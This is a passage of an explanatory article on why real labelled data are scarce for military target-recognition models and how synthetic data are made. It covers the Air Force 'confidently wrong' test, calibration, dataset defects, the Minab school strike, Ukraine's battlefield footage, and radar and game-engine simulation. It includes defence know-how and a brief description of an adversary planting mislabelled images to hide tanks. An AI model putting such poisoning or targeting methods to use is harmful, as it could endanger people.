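# Scarce real data, synthetic data and the failure of high-stakes AI models

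## What training data do, and what can be wrong with them

Most software that recognises objects in images learns from examples. Developers collect pictures, label each one with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. In defence, medicine and transport, they often have too few real examples to do this well, so many now add artificial ones. In December 2021, a US Air Force general described a test in which a model failed badly and its confidence figures did not reveal the failure.

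Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well at first, when its data came from one sensor and the target was a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle. The program then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, put its accuracy on the new data at about 25%, while the program's confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had chosen the training data, not the algorithm.

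The public record of this test is thin. Air Force Magazine (2021) listed the story in its daily report of December 13, so the program belongs to an earlier generation of models. The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed at once, so an outsider can't tell which change caused the failure. Retellings have also changed the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the missiles as surface-to-air, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, links the 25% figure to "real conditions", while Defense One mentions only a second sensor. Defense One does mention artificial training data as a growing practice in military targeting, but it does not establish that this program used them or that they caused the failure.

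### Learning from labelled examples

Target recognition is usually a problem of supervised learning, which means learning from inputs that come with answers. An example is one input, such as an image of a vehicle. Its label is the answer attached to it, such as "T-72 tank". The training set is the whole collection of such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image and y its label. The model contains a large number of adjustable values, its weights, written θ. For any image it computes a probability p(y | x; θ) for every class of vehicle on its list. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small, and the usual loss for this kind of task is

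L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The loss on one example is close to zero when the model gives the labelled class a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The formula contains only images and labels, with no separate term for whether a tank is present, so training moves the weights towards a wrong label just as strongly as towards a right one. If the grass around a tank predicts the label as well as the tank does, a model that has learned to recognise the grass gets an equally low loss.

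Developers therefore hold back some images as a test set and measure accuracy on them after training the model on the rest. A model that does well on new examples generalises. But a test score is evidence only about inputs that resemble the test set. A difference between the training data and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, uses the term "brittleness" for a model's inability to cope with conditions outside a narrow range.

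*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) provides a much cleaner version of the Air Force comparison. It uses a public collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types and varies only the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. Every model was trained on the same number of images, 230 per vehicle type. A model trained only on images taken at 15° scored 88% on held-out images from that angle, 55% at 30°, 41% at 45° and 22% at 60°. Guessing would score 2.5%. A change of angle alone can therefore cause a drop as large as the one Simpson described. This doesn't show that the angle caused the drop in 2021, since the sensors and models in the two cases may have had little in common.

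More surprisingly, Shaya found that a greater variety of training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. With a 15° gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57.9% for models trained at one angle and 56.3% for models trained at three. Accuracy depended instead on how close the nearest training angle was to the test angle. The work is a single-author preprint, but each figure is a mean over three training runs that differ little.

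### Confidence and calibration

The 90% in Simpson's account is the part of the story that worried him most. A classifier of this kind first computes a raw score z for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the largest pₖ, and its confidence is usually that largest value. Because the values must add up to one across the listed classes, a vehicle of an unlisted type still gets an answer, sometimes a confident one. The confidence comes from the same training as the answer, so it is not an independent check on the answer.

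A model is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the answers it gives at 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a paper on satellite imagery, uses the standard way to check this. The researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and subtract the average confidence in each bin from the accuracy there. A negative result means overconfidence. A single summary figure, the expected calibration error, is the average size of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

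ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If Simpson's two figures are averages over the whole test, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65, and the expected calibration error is at least 0.65 however the answers fall into bins. A model with the same accuracy but 25% confidence would have been far less dangerous, since an operator would have known to ignore it.

This kind of overconfidence apparently still occurs in radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes detectors that tend to make overconfident predictions once the echoes they receive differ from the training data. Image classifiers have improved on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older ones go from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the images depart further from the training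 data, whereas current ones start out somewhat underconfident on familiar data and move only slightly towards overconfidence. The 2021 case is therefore a poor guide to how a new image model will behave by default.

Poor calibration remains a problem, and a simple correction after training will not fix it. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of known examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite images. When the constant was fitted on clean images, the expected calibration error on images with added cloud was 0.403, compared with 0.400 without correction. The correction did not help because clean images contain no information about how cloud affects the model. Combining several models helped somewhat, and a different type of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence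 under heavy cloud, but no method removed the problem. Anyone who needs reliable confidence figures has to measure calibration under the conditions of use, which requires labelled examples from those conditions.

### When errors matter most

An application is high-stakes when its errors are harmful, hard to reverse and tend to occur in rare cases. A missile strike, for example, cannot be undone. The third condition is easy to overlook because a model can have high average accuracy even if it gets rare cases wrong. If one vehicle in a hundred on a road is an ambulance, a model that labels every ambulance as a military truck but gets everything else right is 99% accurate.

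In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used in development, and that war makes each of these harder to achieve. He expects failures that are certain to happen but can't be foreseen individually. That seems right for rare cases in particular, because a developer who could list them all in advance could also collect examples of them.

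### Five defects in training data

Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018) warned that a military dataset may be too small, mislabelled, inaccurate or falsified by an enemy. A slightly finer division is more useful because different faults need different remedies.

- Too few examples: the training set holds a dozen images of a rare missile launcher, and the model cannot learn to tell it from an ordinary lorry.
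- Unrepresentative examples: there are thousands of images of a tank, but all of them show it from the same angle in the same field.
- Wrong labels: an analyst has marked an inflatable decoy as a real tank.
- Outdated labels: the trucks at a depot carry the label "military", which was correct until the army sold them to a haulage firm.
- Planted examples: an adversary has slipped in images of tanks with a painted stripe and the label "lorry", so that a stripe will later hide a real tank.

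More data of the same kind can fix only a shortage. If the dataset is unrepresentative, adding more won't help and may make the defect harder to see. MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for radar recognition for over 25 years, and modern models score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a model on the thin border of ground that remained. The model still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground differs systematically between vehicle types in both the training and test images, so the usual test can't reveal that a model is relying on the ground instead of the vehicle.

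The newer collection of civilian vehicles let Shaya test models on terrain that was absent from the training set. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the familiar scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Models trained and tested on the vehicle alone, with the surroundings blanked out, reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had been lowering accuracy there. But removing it recovered only eight of the 74 points lost, so most of the drop must have some other cause, which the experiment does not identify. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images also did poorly on the new scenes, at 16.8%.

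A gap in the training data can also do more harm when other classes are well covered. In another of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle, but for a few the nearest images were 45° away. Accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. The model mistook most of these vehicles for types it had seen at that angle. A team that adds images of common vehicles to its library can therefore make recognition of rare ones worse, even though the overall score will probably rise.

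Wrong and outdated labels are harder to find by inspecting the data. People generally supply the labels, as Breaking Defense explained with the example of telling a tank from a decoy. A label that was wrong from the start looks the same as one that has become outdated. To find the outdated one, somebody has to know when it was attached and check it against current conditions. Unlike wrong or outdated labels, planted examples are chosen for their effect, so we cannot expect them to be scattered at random or to cancel out.

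### Training data and the records a system consults

A deployed system often looks up information, for instance in a database of sites, as well as running a trained model. Errors in those records are easy to confuse with errors in training data. A wrong training label influences the model's weights, so correcting the label changes nothing until someone retrains the model. The system retrieves a database record only at the moment of use, and the record has no influence on the weights, so a correction takes effect at the next lookup. If a target list comes from a database that lists a school as a barracks, even a flawless image classifier does not protect against that error.

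Something similar happened in Iran on February 28, 2026, when a US missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, but *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. US records listed the site as a naval facility. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input. Nobody updated the entry, although others reviewed the building several more times.

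There was apparently also a third kind of error, made by the people relying on the system rather than contained in the training data or the records. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records in Iran, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, adds that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes. Better training data or records would not necessarily have prevented these errors. The Pentagon has not released its report, so these claims rest on anonymous accounts. None of them describes a trained model misreading an image of the school, and it would be wrong to cite Minab as a case of bad training data.

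### Two meanings of "synthetic"

Synthetic data are produced by a simulator, a generative model or an author, rather than recorded from events in the world by a sensor or a person. Defense One describes them, for military targeting, as pictures or video artificially generated from real data. That is a little too narrow, since a developer can also build a virtual replica of a vehicle from drawings and render it from any angle without a photograph.

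The word "synthetic" has an unrelated meaning in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the technology behind the radar images in Shaya's experiments. To pick out fine detail, a radar needs a longer antenna than an aircraft or satellite can carry. A SAR system instead records echoes from many points along the flight path and combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all. Only the aperture, meaning the antenna, is synthetic. The echoes come from real objects, so an ordinary SAR image of a tank is real data, usually called "measured" data in radar work. A SAR image is synthetic data if a computer calculated the echoes from a digital model of the tank.

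## Why real labelled data run short in defence and other safety-critical work

Developers of military AI can lack training data even when armed forces record a great deal of footage. They need labelled examples of particular objects under the conditions in which the model will operate, and most footage either shows something else or has no labels. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of the Ukrainian non-profit OCHI, told Reuters that his system had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). Yet *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a scarcity of real data good enough to train military models (Deng, 2023).

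Military systems also tend to collect data as a by-product of other work. Deng gives the example of a drone that flies at high altitude and so films everything from steep angles. Even many hours of its footage may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low.

### How many combinations there are

A rough count shows how quickly the need for examples grows. Suppose a model has to recognise ten types of vehicle. The developer wants to cover 36 viewing directions (one every 10°), five elevation angles, four configurations, such as hatches open or shut, and five backgrounds. The number of combinations is

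10 × 36 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 36,000

That is one image per combination, without varying the weather or damage. Including four kinds of weather and three states of damage would raise the total to 432,000 images.

A collection of 36,000 images would cover all 36,000 combinations only if somebody planned every shot. If images arrive at random, with every combination equally likely, the chance that a given combination is still missing after n images is about e^(−n/36,000). After 36,000 images, about 37% of the combinations, or roughly 13,000, would have no example. Covering every combination would take roughly 400,000 images on average. Real collections would leave more gaps because they are less even. A patrol, for example, passes the same road from the same side day after day.

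The count overstates the need, because a model doesn't need an example of every case. It can often recognise a tank at 45° after training on images at 40° and 50°. But Shaya's radar models already did poorly at a gap of 15°, so five elevation angles is not excessive for radar. Models trained on ordinary photographs may tolerate larger gaps.

### Events that seldom happen

Some examples are scarce because the events are rare. Deng uses an example from US Army researchers, a disaster-relief system that would spot people who have climbed onto their roofs to escape a flood. There is little footage to train such a system on, and more can't be collected until another flood happens.

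If an event happens once in 10,000 hours of recording, the time needed to collect 100 examples is, on average,

100 ÷ (1/10,000) = 1,000,000 hours

A single camera would take 114 years to record a million hours. A thousand cameras running continuously would take about six weeks, so the recording is feasible for a large organisation. Because the number of events recorded varies by chance, a developer who wants a 95% chance of getting at least 100 needs about 1.17 million hours, assuming the events occur independently. Finding the events afterwards may be harder. Someone who watched a million hours of footage at normal speed, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 500 years, and software can only shorten the search if it already recognises the event reasonably well.

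OCHI's two million hours would contain about 200 events of this kind, but rare events in war often come in clusters. A hundred clips of ambushes filmed on one road during one week share the same weather, vehicles and terrain, so they give a model much less variety to train on than a hundred clips from different places and times.

Serious road accidents happen far less than once in every 10,000 hours of driving. The US road safety regulator estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 people had died for every 100 million miles driven in the previous year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 2.8 million hours, so recording 100 deaths would take around 280 million hours. To get more data, carmakers can study near misses, which are much more common, and stage collisions with dummies on a test track. An army can also stage scenes with its own vehicles, but usually not with its opponent's.

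### An adversary's equipment and the MSTAR dataset

Developers can't photograph a hostile army's newest launcher from all sides. They may have satellite images, propaganda films and parade pictures, but a parade shows a clean vehicle on a city street from roughly eye level, which differs from a drone's view of it in a wood. Captured equipment provides better data. In June 2026, Ukraine launched a service called TrophyLab to share information on captured Russian weapons. *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi* (Nordmo, 2026) quotes the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as calling every captured missile, drone and vehicle a source of knowledge. But the adversary must already have used the weapon and lost it in a condition worth measuring, so a state at peace has no comparable supply.

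The MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) benchmark illustrates how much researchers depend on the few measurements available. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force sponsored flights that recorded parked vehicles by radar at a resolution of about 30 cm. The ten types in the standard public set are nine Soviet-designed vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and an American bulldozer. Researchers usually train a model on about 2,700 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on about 2,400 taken at 15°.

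The training images cover ten vehicle types and 36 directions, but essentially one elevation angle, one configuration and one kind of background. They therefore cover 360 of the 36,000 combinations counted above, or 1%, with seven or eight images for each. The full release contains some steeper angles and several individual T-72s, which allow harder tests, but only for some of the vehicles.

The vehicles in MSTAR are also old designs, the newest of which entered service around 1980. Russian crews in Ukraine have since welded cages and even whole metal sheds onto their tanks, which presumably changes the radar echo a great deal, and MSTAR contains no tanks modified in this way. Its vehicles were parked in open ground, so researchers can learn little from them about vehicles under trees or beside walls. High scores on MSTAR are therefore weak evidence about recognition in a current war, even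 setting aside the background clues that Shaya found.

Researchers can't fairly be blamed for using the older dataset, because measuring a new one would require an aircraft, a radar, a test range and a collection of foreign military vehicles. Whoever funded that work would have good reasons to keep the results secret. Shaya's newer collection doesn't fill the gap because it contains civilian cars, which can't substitute for military vehicles such as missile launchers.

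### Secrecy and separate databases

An armed force may own the images a developer needs and still be unable to supply them, because training data can reveal what a sensor can see and where it was. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, anonymises its battlefield data and releases them after a delay to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). British companies that use the data have to work inside a secure system and can't download them.

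Departments within a single defence ministry often can't see each other's data. Deng's evidence for this is mainly a survey of US defence personnel. Only 13% of active-duty respondents and 32% of civilians said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Most active-duty respondents (65%) agreed that troops spend more time looking for the right data than using them, and only 11% said that data reach the appropriate analysts at least 75% of the time. Respondents named separate databases, divisions between departments, limited bandwidth and limited tagging among the main obstacles.

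The survey is Government Business Council's *Advancing ISR at the Edge* (July 2020), on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). It predates several large investments in labelling. According to Booz Allen, a defence contractor that helped carry it out, the respondents were just over 300 senior people from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Booz Allen sells data services to these organisations, so it has an interest in finding that they have a problem.

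Despite the small sample, the difference between the groups would probably be real if half the respondents were on active duty, because the 13% would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points and the 32% a margin of seven or eight. This assumes a random sample, and it's unclear whether 300 senior officials are typical of the people who work with the data. The survey also collected opinions about an agency's systems and didn't measure how many images had correct labels.

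The survey may also be limited as evidence about AI, because its main subject was how information reaches people in the field. In that setting, labelling a video can mean recording its date, place and subject so that a colleague can find it. A training label is much more specific, such as a box around each vehicle in each frame, marked with the vehicle's type. An agency could catalogue its videos well and still have no training labels. The survey better supports the claim that US forces had trouble finding their own data than any estimate of how many training examples they had.

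The difficulty doesn't seem to be limited to the United States. Deng notes that the defence data strategies Australia, Britain and Canada published in 2021 describe similar problems, including data that other departments cannot see and a lack of common standards. Planners also tended to neglect data requirements in the first phase of developing new equipment. Deng concludes that defence organisations can't solve these problems through engineering alone. That seems right, and it applies to synthetic data too, because generating missing images with a simulator won't get departments to share the images they already have.

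### The cost of expert labels

Labelling the recordings also takes expertise. Most adults can label a photograph of a cat, but far fewer can tell one Soviet-designed tank from another in a thermal image, and a radar image of either tank may look to a layman like a patch of bright dots. The labeller may also need a security clearance. Hospitals have a similar problem, because the people qualified to outline a tumour on a scan are doctors who are already short of time.

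A US contract gives some idea of what labelling costs. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, gave the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). That is about $100 million a year if the agency spends the full amount. We can't calculate a price per label from this total, because it is a maximum and covers work for many kinds of image recognition.

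Video takes even more work to label. Half a million hours contain 1.8 billion seconds. If people labelled one frame per second and spent ten seconds on each, the job would take five million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people. In practice, companies label only some of the frames or have people check labels proposed by software. Both methods save a great deal of work, but hasty checking can leave the software's mistakes in the dataset.

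### Privacy law

Privacy law restricts the use of personal data even when the images exist and an expert has labelled them. Rare diseases are probably the clearest case. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000, and many are far rarer. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital that serves a million people will have about ten patients with it. A developer who wants 100 examples needs records from ten such hospitals, perhaps in several countries. Removing the patients' names may not protect them, because a very rare diagnosis together with an age and a home town can identify someone.

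Moving such records across borders carries a legal risk. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UNIDIR researchers for the Canadian think tank CIGI, recalls the complaint that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems made against Facebook's Irish company in 2013. It led to rulings in 2015 and 2020 in which the EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. The case did not concern medicine, but a European hospital that wanted to pool scans with an American developer would have had to reconsider its legal basis after each ruling.

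The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows states to restrict its rights and duties for national security and defence. CIGI stresses that these restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, and that governments must therefore justify them case by case. But the regulation doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. A defence ministry may therefore have more freedom than CIGI's account suggests. A company that builds a product for both military and civilian customers has less freedom, because it's hard to claim the exemption for data that also train the civilian version.

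### Conditions that change faster than datasets

A dataset can also become unrepresentative while its developers are still assembling it. CUAS Hub, a trade site on defence against drones, reports that drone designs in Ukraine evolve every six weeks. The figure is second-hand, and not every change alters a drone's appearance. But if the figure is even roughly right, a team that takes three months to collect and label data and train a model will deliver one that is two generations behind. Deng describes a similar problem in defence ministries, where analysts receive so much material that the right data are often obsolete by the time they find them.

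The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that neither Russia nor Ukraine has a drone model that adapts by itself. Its study found that people still need to modify and retrain the machine-learning models for new or complex environments. Each change therefore requires new labelled data, so a single large purchase cannot meet the need. Even correctly labelled images of last spring's drone may be of little help with the current one.

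### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine is the main counter-example to the claim that real military data are scarce. On March 12, 2026, Fedorov announced that Ukrainian companies and allied nations could train AI models on the country's drone videos and other battlefield data (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described the collection as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. It said new data arrive continuously and Ukraine already uses the data to train target recognition in Delta, its battle-management system.

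Access has since widened. According to DroneXL (2026), an agreement that Ukraine and Britain signed on August 24 made Britain the first foreign partner inside the platform, Avengers AI Labs. By late September, Livingstone reported, the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. The platform then held more than five million annotated frames of objects including tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

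Private sellers have also entered the market. In June 2026, Enabled Intelligence offered approved users in Ukraine and in NATO countries, including the United States, what it said was more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the imagery was already labelled and validated. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry has built its own platform to give drone developers access to combat data, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is Russian state media, so these claims need independent confirmation.

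This footage solves much of the problem for anyone who builds drones for use in Ukraine. It shows an adversary's actual equipment, with mud, smoke and camouflage, and behaviour that would be difficult to stage. Kramer's *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models* mentions drivers who swerve and soldiers who jump aside or throw things as a drone closes in, and a guidance system needs examples of these last moments.

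Even here, the footage probably has a gap. Kramer reports that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail, because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. These drones send their video to the pilot by radio and are often destroyed, so when jamming cuts the video link, the archive will lack the final approach. Developers want autonomous guidance largely for these conditions, so the most useful footage may be the hardest to record.

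The quantity of labels is also less impressive than the headline numbers suggest. Five million frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames per second. Ukraine has presumably chosen frames from many flights, so they are far more varied than 46 hours from one camera, but they are still a tiny fraction of what drones in the war have recorded. Enabled Intelligence's collection would run to 54 billion frames at the same rate, and people are very unlikely to have inspected each one. "Pre-labelled" could mean a careful box around every vehicle or a description of each clip, and a buyer would need to find out which. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, which makes it harder to judge how representative it is.

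The Ukrainian platform's security also limits what developers can check. Yurii Myronenko, an official at the ministry, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code for training on the platform and that nobody can copy the data out. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and access, but developers who can't handle the footage directly will find it harder to notice a wrong label, or a field that appears in the background of every picture of one kind of tank. The delay before release could also leave the newest drone designs out of the training set if it lasts longer than six weeks.

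Ukraine's own figures are encouraging but difficult to interpret. According to The Record, the ministry claims that systems trained on these data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure depends on how many targets the systems missed, which in a war can at best be estimated. The claim also doesn't cover how often the systems mark something that isn't a target. The figures support the view that real data have made these models useful, but another army couldn't use them to judge how well the models would work elsewhere.

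The limits of the footage are clearest in other theatres. Ukraine has no jungle or tropical coast, so the collection can't literally offer "every weather condition, every terrain type", as Kant said it does. The war there also involves few Chinese or North Korean armoured vehicles, so someone who wanted to recognise those would have to start again with few examples. Drone video is also of little use for training a model for sonar or satellite radar. Livingstone reports that the Ukrainian platform also holds other sensor data, but recordings from one sensor can't simply replace those from another.

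The footage also raises a question of consent. It includes attacks on people, some of whom presumably died on camera, and it's hard to see how any of them could have agreed to this use. Anonymising the data protects Ukrainian personnel who are still fighting, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people filmed. Kramer reports ethical concerns about using such videos and notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Ukrainian officials reply that humans will decide whether to use lethal force, and supporters of AI targeting argue that greater precision can reduce civilian deaths. Those replies address what the trained models will do, but they don't settle whether a company should be able to build a product from recordings of people being killed.

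## How synthetic training data are made and labelled

In June 2026, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) asked companies for software that would let its own staff generate synthetic training images. It needs images suited to particular settings, because drone footage from Ukraine, for example, is of little help to someone who has to recognise boats off a tropical coast. The notice, quoted in DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks ‘self-service’ synthetic data generation platform to boost drones’ computer vision* (2026), lists cost, access and the difficulty of recording rare events as reasons for the request. SOCOM planned to choose one supplier in October.

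SOFWERX's *PEO-SDA* (2026), a transcript of official answers to interested companies, reports that SOCOM mainly wants video of coasts and open sea at about 30 frames per second, with a box around each object. A 30-second clip would contain about 900 labelled images. Bidders should expect descriptions of scenarios at first, without real recordings to copy. SOCOM gives realism a lot of weight, although it has set no minimum, and will also consider whether the data improve its models. It may also use some of the data for testing, which is riskier because a test can't reveal mistaken assumptions that it shares with the training data.

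The Pentagon's National Security Innovation Network and three other defence and intelligence bodies have already run a prize challenge for synthetic image data (NSIN, 2023). Companies now claim military uses for their products. Defence Industry Europe's *Duality AI joins U.S. Army’s XM30 programme to advance counter-drone AI technology* describes a simulator for training and testing a drone-recognition model for the army's planned infantry fighting vehicle. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports a partnership between the synthetic data firm AI Verse and the Swedish company Scaleout, also for counter-drone models. Both articles rely on the companies' own statements. TechRadar's *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage to be used*, by contrast, presents Enabled Intelligence's real footage as a way to avoid relying on synthetic data.

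What these buyers and sellers call synthetic data can come from five quite different methods, and each builds in its own kind of error.

### Physics simulation

A physics simulator computes what a sensor would record if a described scene were real. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulators of radar images, MOCEM and Salsa. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. The French company Scalian DS wrote both simulators and has been developing MOCEM for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years. The researchers work for the company or the ministry, so the developers are testing their own tools, although the tests use the public MSTAR images.

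To simulate a radar image of a T-72 tank, the user loads a 3D model, whose surface is a mesh of small flat facets, and gives each facet a material that determines how strongly it reflects radar waves. The user also sets the radar's viewing angle, resolution and noise level, and places a piece of ground under the tank. Camus and colleagues used generic materials and ready-made 3D models from the internet.

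Salsa then sends a dense bundle of rays towards the tank. Each ray bounces from facet to facet as light does between mirrors, up to five times in this study. At the last facet, the program calculates the strength and phase of the wave that returns to the radar. The phase is the wave's position in its cycle, and it determines whether two echoes reinforce or cancel each other. Salsa adds up the echoes on an image grid:

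s(x) = Σₖ aₖ · exp(iφₖ) · δ(x − xₖ)

Here aₖ is the strength of echo k, φₖ is its phase, xₖ is its position and δ stands for a single sharp point. The researchers call the result a source image. It is what a perfect radar would produce, without noise or blur. Another step turns it into the output of a particular radar:

I(x) = |(h ∗ s)(x) + n(x)|

I(x) is the final image, h describes how the radar blurs a single point, the asterisk applies that blur to every point, and n is thermal noise.

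MOCEM makes its source image by searching the mesh for shapes known to return strong echoes, such as a flat plate or a corner where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, and calculating each echo from a ready-made formula. It checks every facet, so it doesn't miss small parts that fall between two rays, as a ray tracer can. But the form used here leaves out echoes that don't fit one of its standard shapes, whereas Salsa doesn't rely on a set list of shapes.

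In both programs, the labels come from the user's inputs, so nobody has to inspect the image to label it. If the user loads the T-72 model and enters a viewing angle, the image is labelled with that vehicle and angle.

The most accurate simulators solve the full equations of electromagnetism, which takes too long for tens of thousands of images. MOCEM and Salsa save time by treating radar waves as rays, an approximation that works when the wavelength is much smaller than the object. They also compute the echoes only for the midpoint of the radar's flight path. A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along that path, so the simulated images lack effects such as a shadow that changes gradually during the flight.

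Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, measured how much accuracy Salsa loses when it uses fewer rays. They used a single gaming graphics card to generate 21,600 images of ten vehicles, each seen from 720 directions at three depression angles. They then trained models on these images and tested the models on real MSTAR images.

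| Area covered by each ray | Time for 21,600 images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm² | about 7 hours | close to 85% |
| 1 cm² | about 7 minutes | 85% |
| 10 cm² | about 1 minute | 81.5% |
| 100 cm² | about 1 minute | 79.5% |
| 1,000 cm² | about 1 minute | 41.6% |

Going from 1 cm² to 1 mm² took sixty times as long and brought no improvement. At 1 cm², generating one image for each of the 36,000 combinations counted in the previous section would take about 12 minutes in total, although someone would first have to model the open hatches and the backgrounds. MOCEM is slower, needing a few minutes per image, but one processor can typically run 32 jobs at once. At three minutes per image, the 21,600 images would take about 34 hours.

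The table also suggests that most of the remaining error comes from something other than the number of rays. The 3D model is a likely source. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about 3 cm. If a reflecting part of the model is 0.75 cm too far from the radar, its echo travels an extra 1.5 cm, or half a wavelength. Two echoes that should reinforce each other may then cancel. A model downloaded from the internet is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere.

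The ground matters too, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil around it. When Camus and colleagues left these bounces out, accuracy on real images was 77.9%. Adding perfectly flat ground raised it only to 79.4%, while the best of nine rough surfaces raised it to 86.4%. When they instead picked one of the nine surfaces at random each time they used a training image, individual models averaged 86.5%, and nobody had to guess the right surface. This strategy, called domain randomisation, is useful when developers know that something varies but don't know its value in the field.

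### Game-engine rendering

Developers can use video game engines to create synthetic images like those from ordinary cameras. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025) used Unreal Engine to build a dataset with six military categories, described in *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*. The paper appeared in December 2025 but dates the dataset to 2023. The researchers took 3D models of tanks, helicopters, drones and soldiers from an online marketplace and placed them in ready-made forests, a Mediterranean landscape and a city park. They altered some colours and textures so that the targets blended into the background. They then steered a virtual camera through the scenes by hand, using Microsoft's AirSim plug-in.

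For each frame, a game engine computes which surface is visible at every pixel and how bright it should be, given the light, the material and the position of the camera. Since it starts from a list of objects, it can also produce a segmentation map, which labels each pixel with the object it shows. The smallest and largest coordinates of a tank's pixels then give an exact box around the visible part of the tank.

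The finished dataset has 5,996 images with 14,944 labelled objects. It underrepresents artillery, which appears 695 times compared with 3,473 for helicopters, because Jeong and colleagues found few suitable 3D models of artillery on the marketplace. Game engines are also designed mainly to look convincing to players, and an image can do that without reproducing how a particular camera records glare or haze.

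The developers' choices also matter. Jeong and colleagues removed frames in which an object was extremely small or unrecognisable. This is reasonable, but distant soldiers also look extremely small in real footage. The researchers give small size as one reason for the poor detection of real soldiers, so the filter may have made the problem worse.

Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, varied their scenes more systematically in Blender, a free 3D graphics program. They put models of military vehicles inside 100 panoramic photographs, which supplied the background and lighting. The distance ranged from 10 to 100 metres, and the vehicles differed in direction, tilt, paint and equipment. Reducing any one of these variations lowered performance on real photographs, so adding more kinds of paint can't compensate for using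 a single viewing direction.

### Compositing

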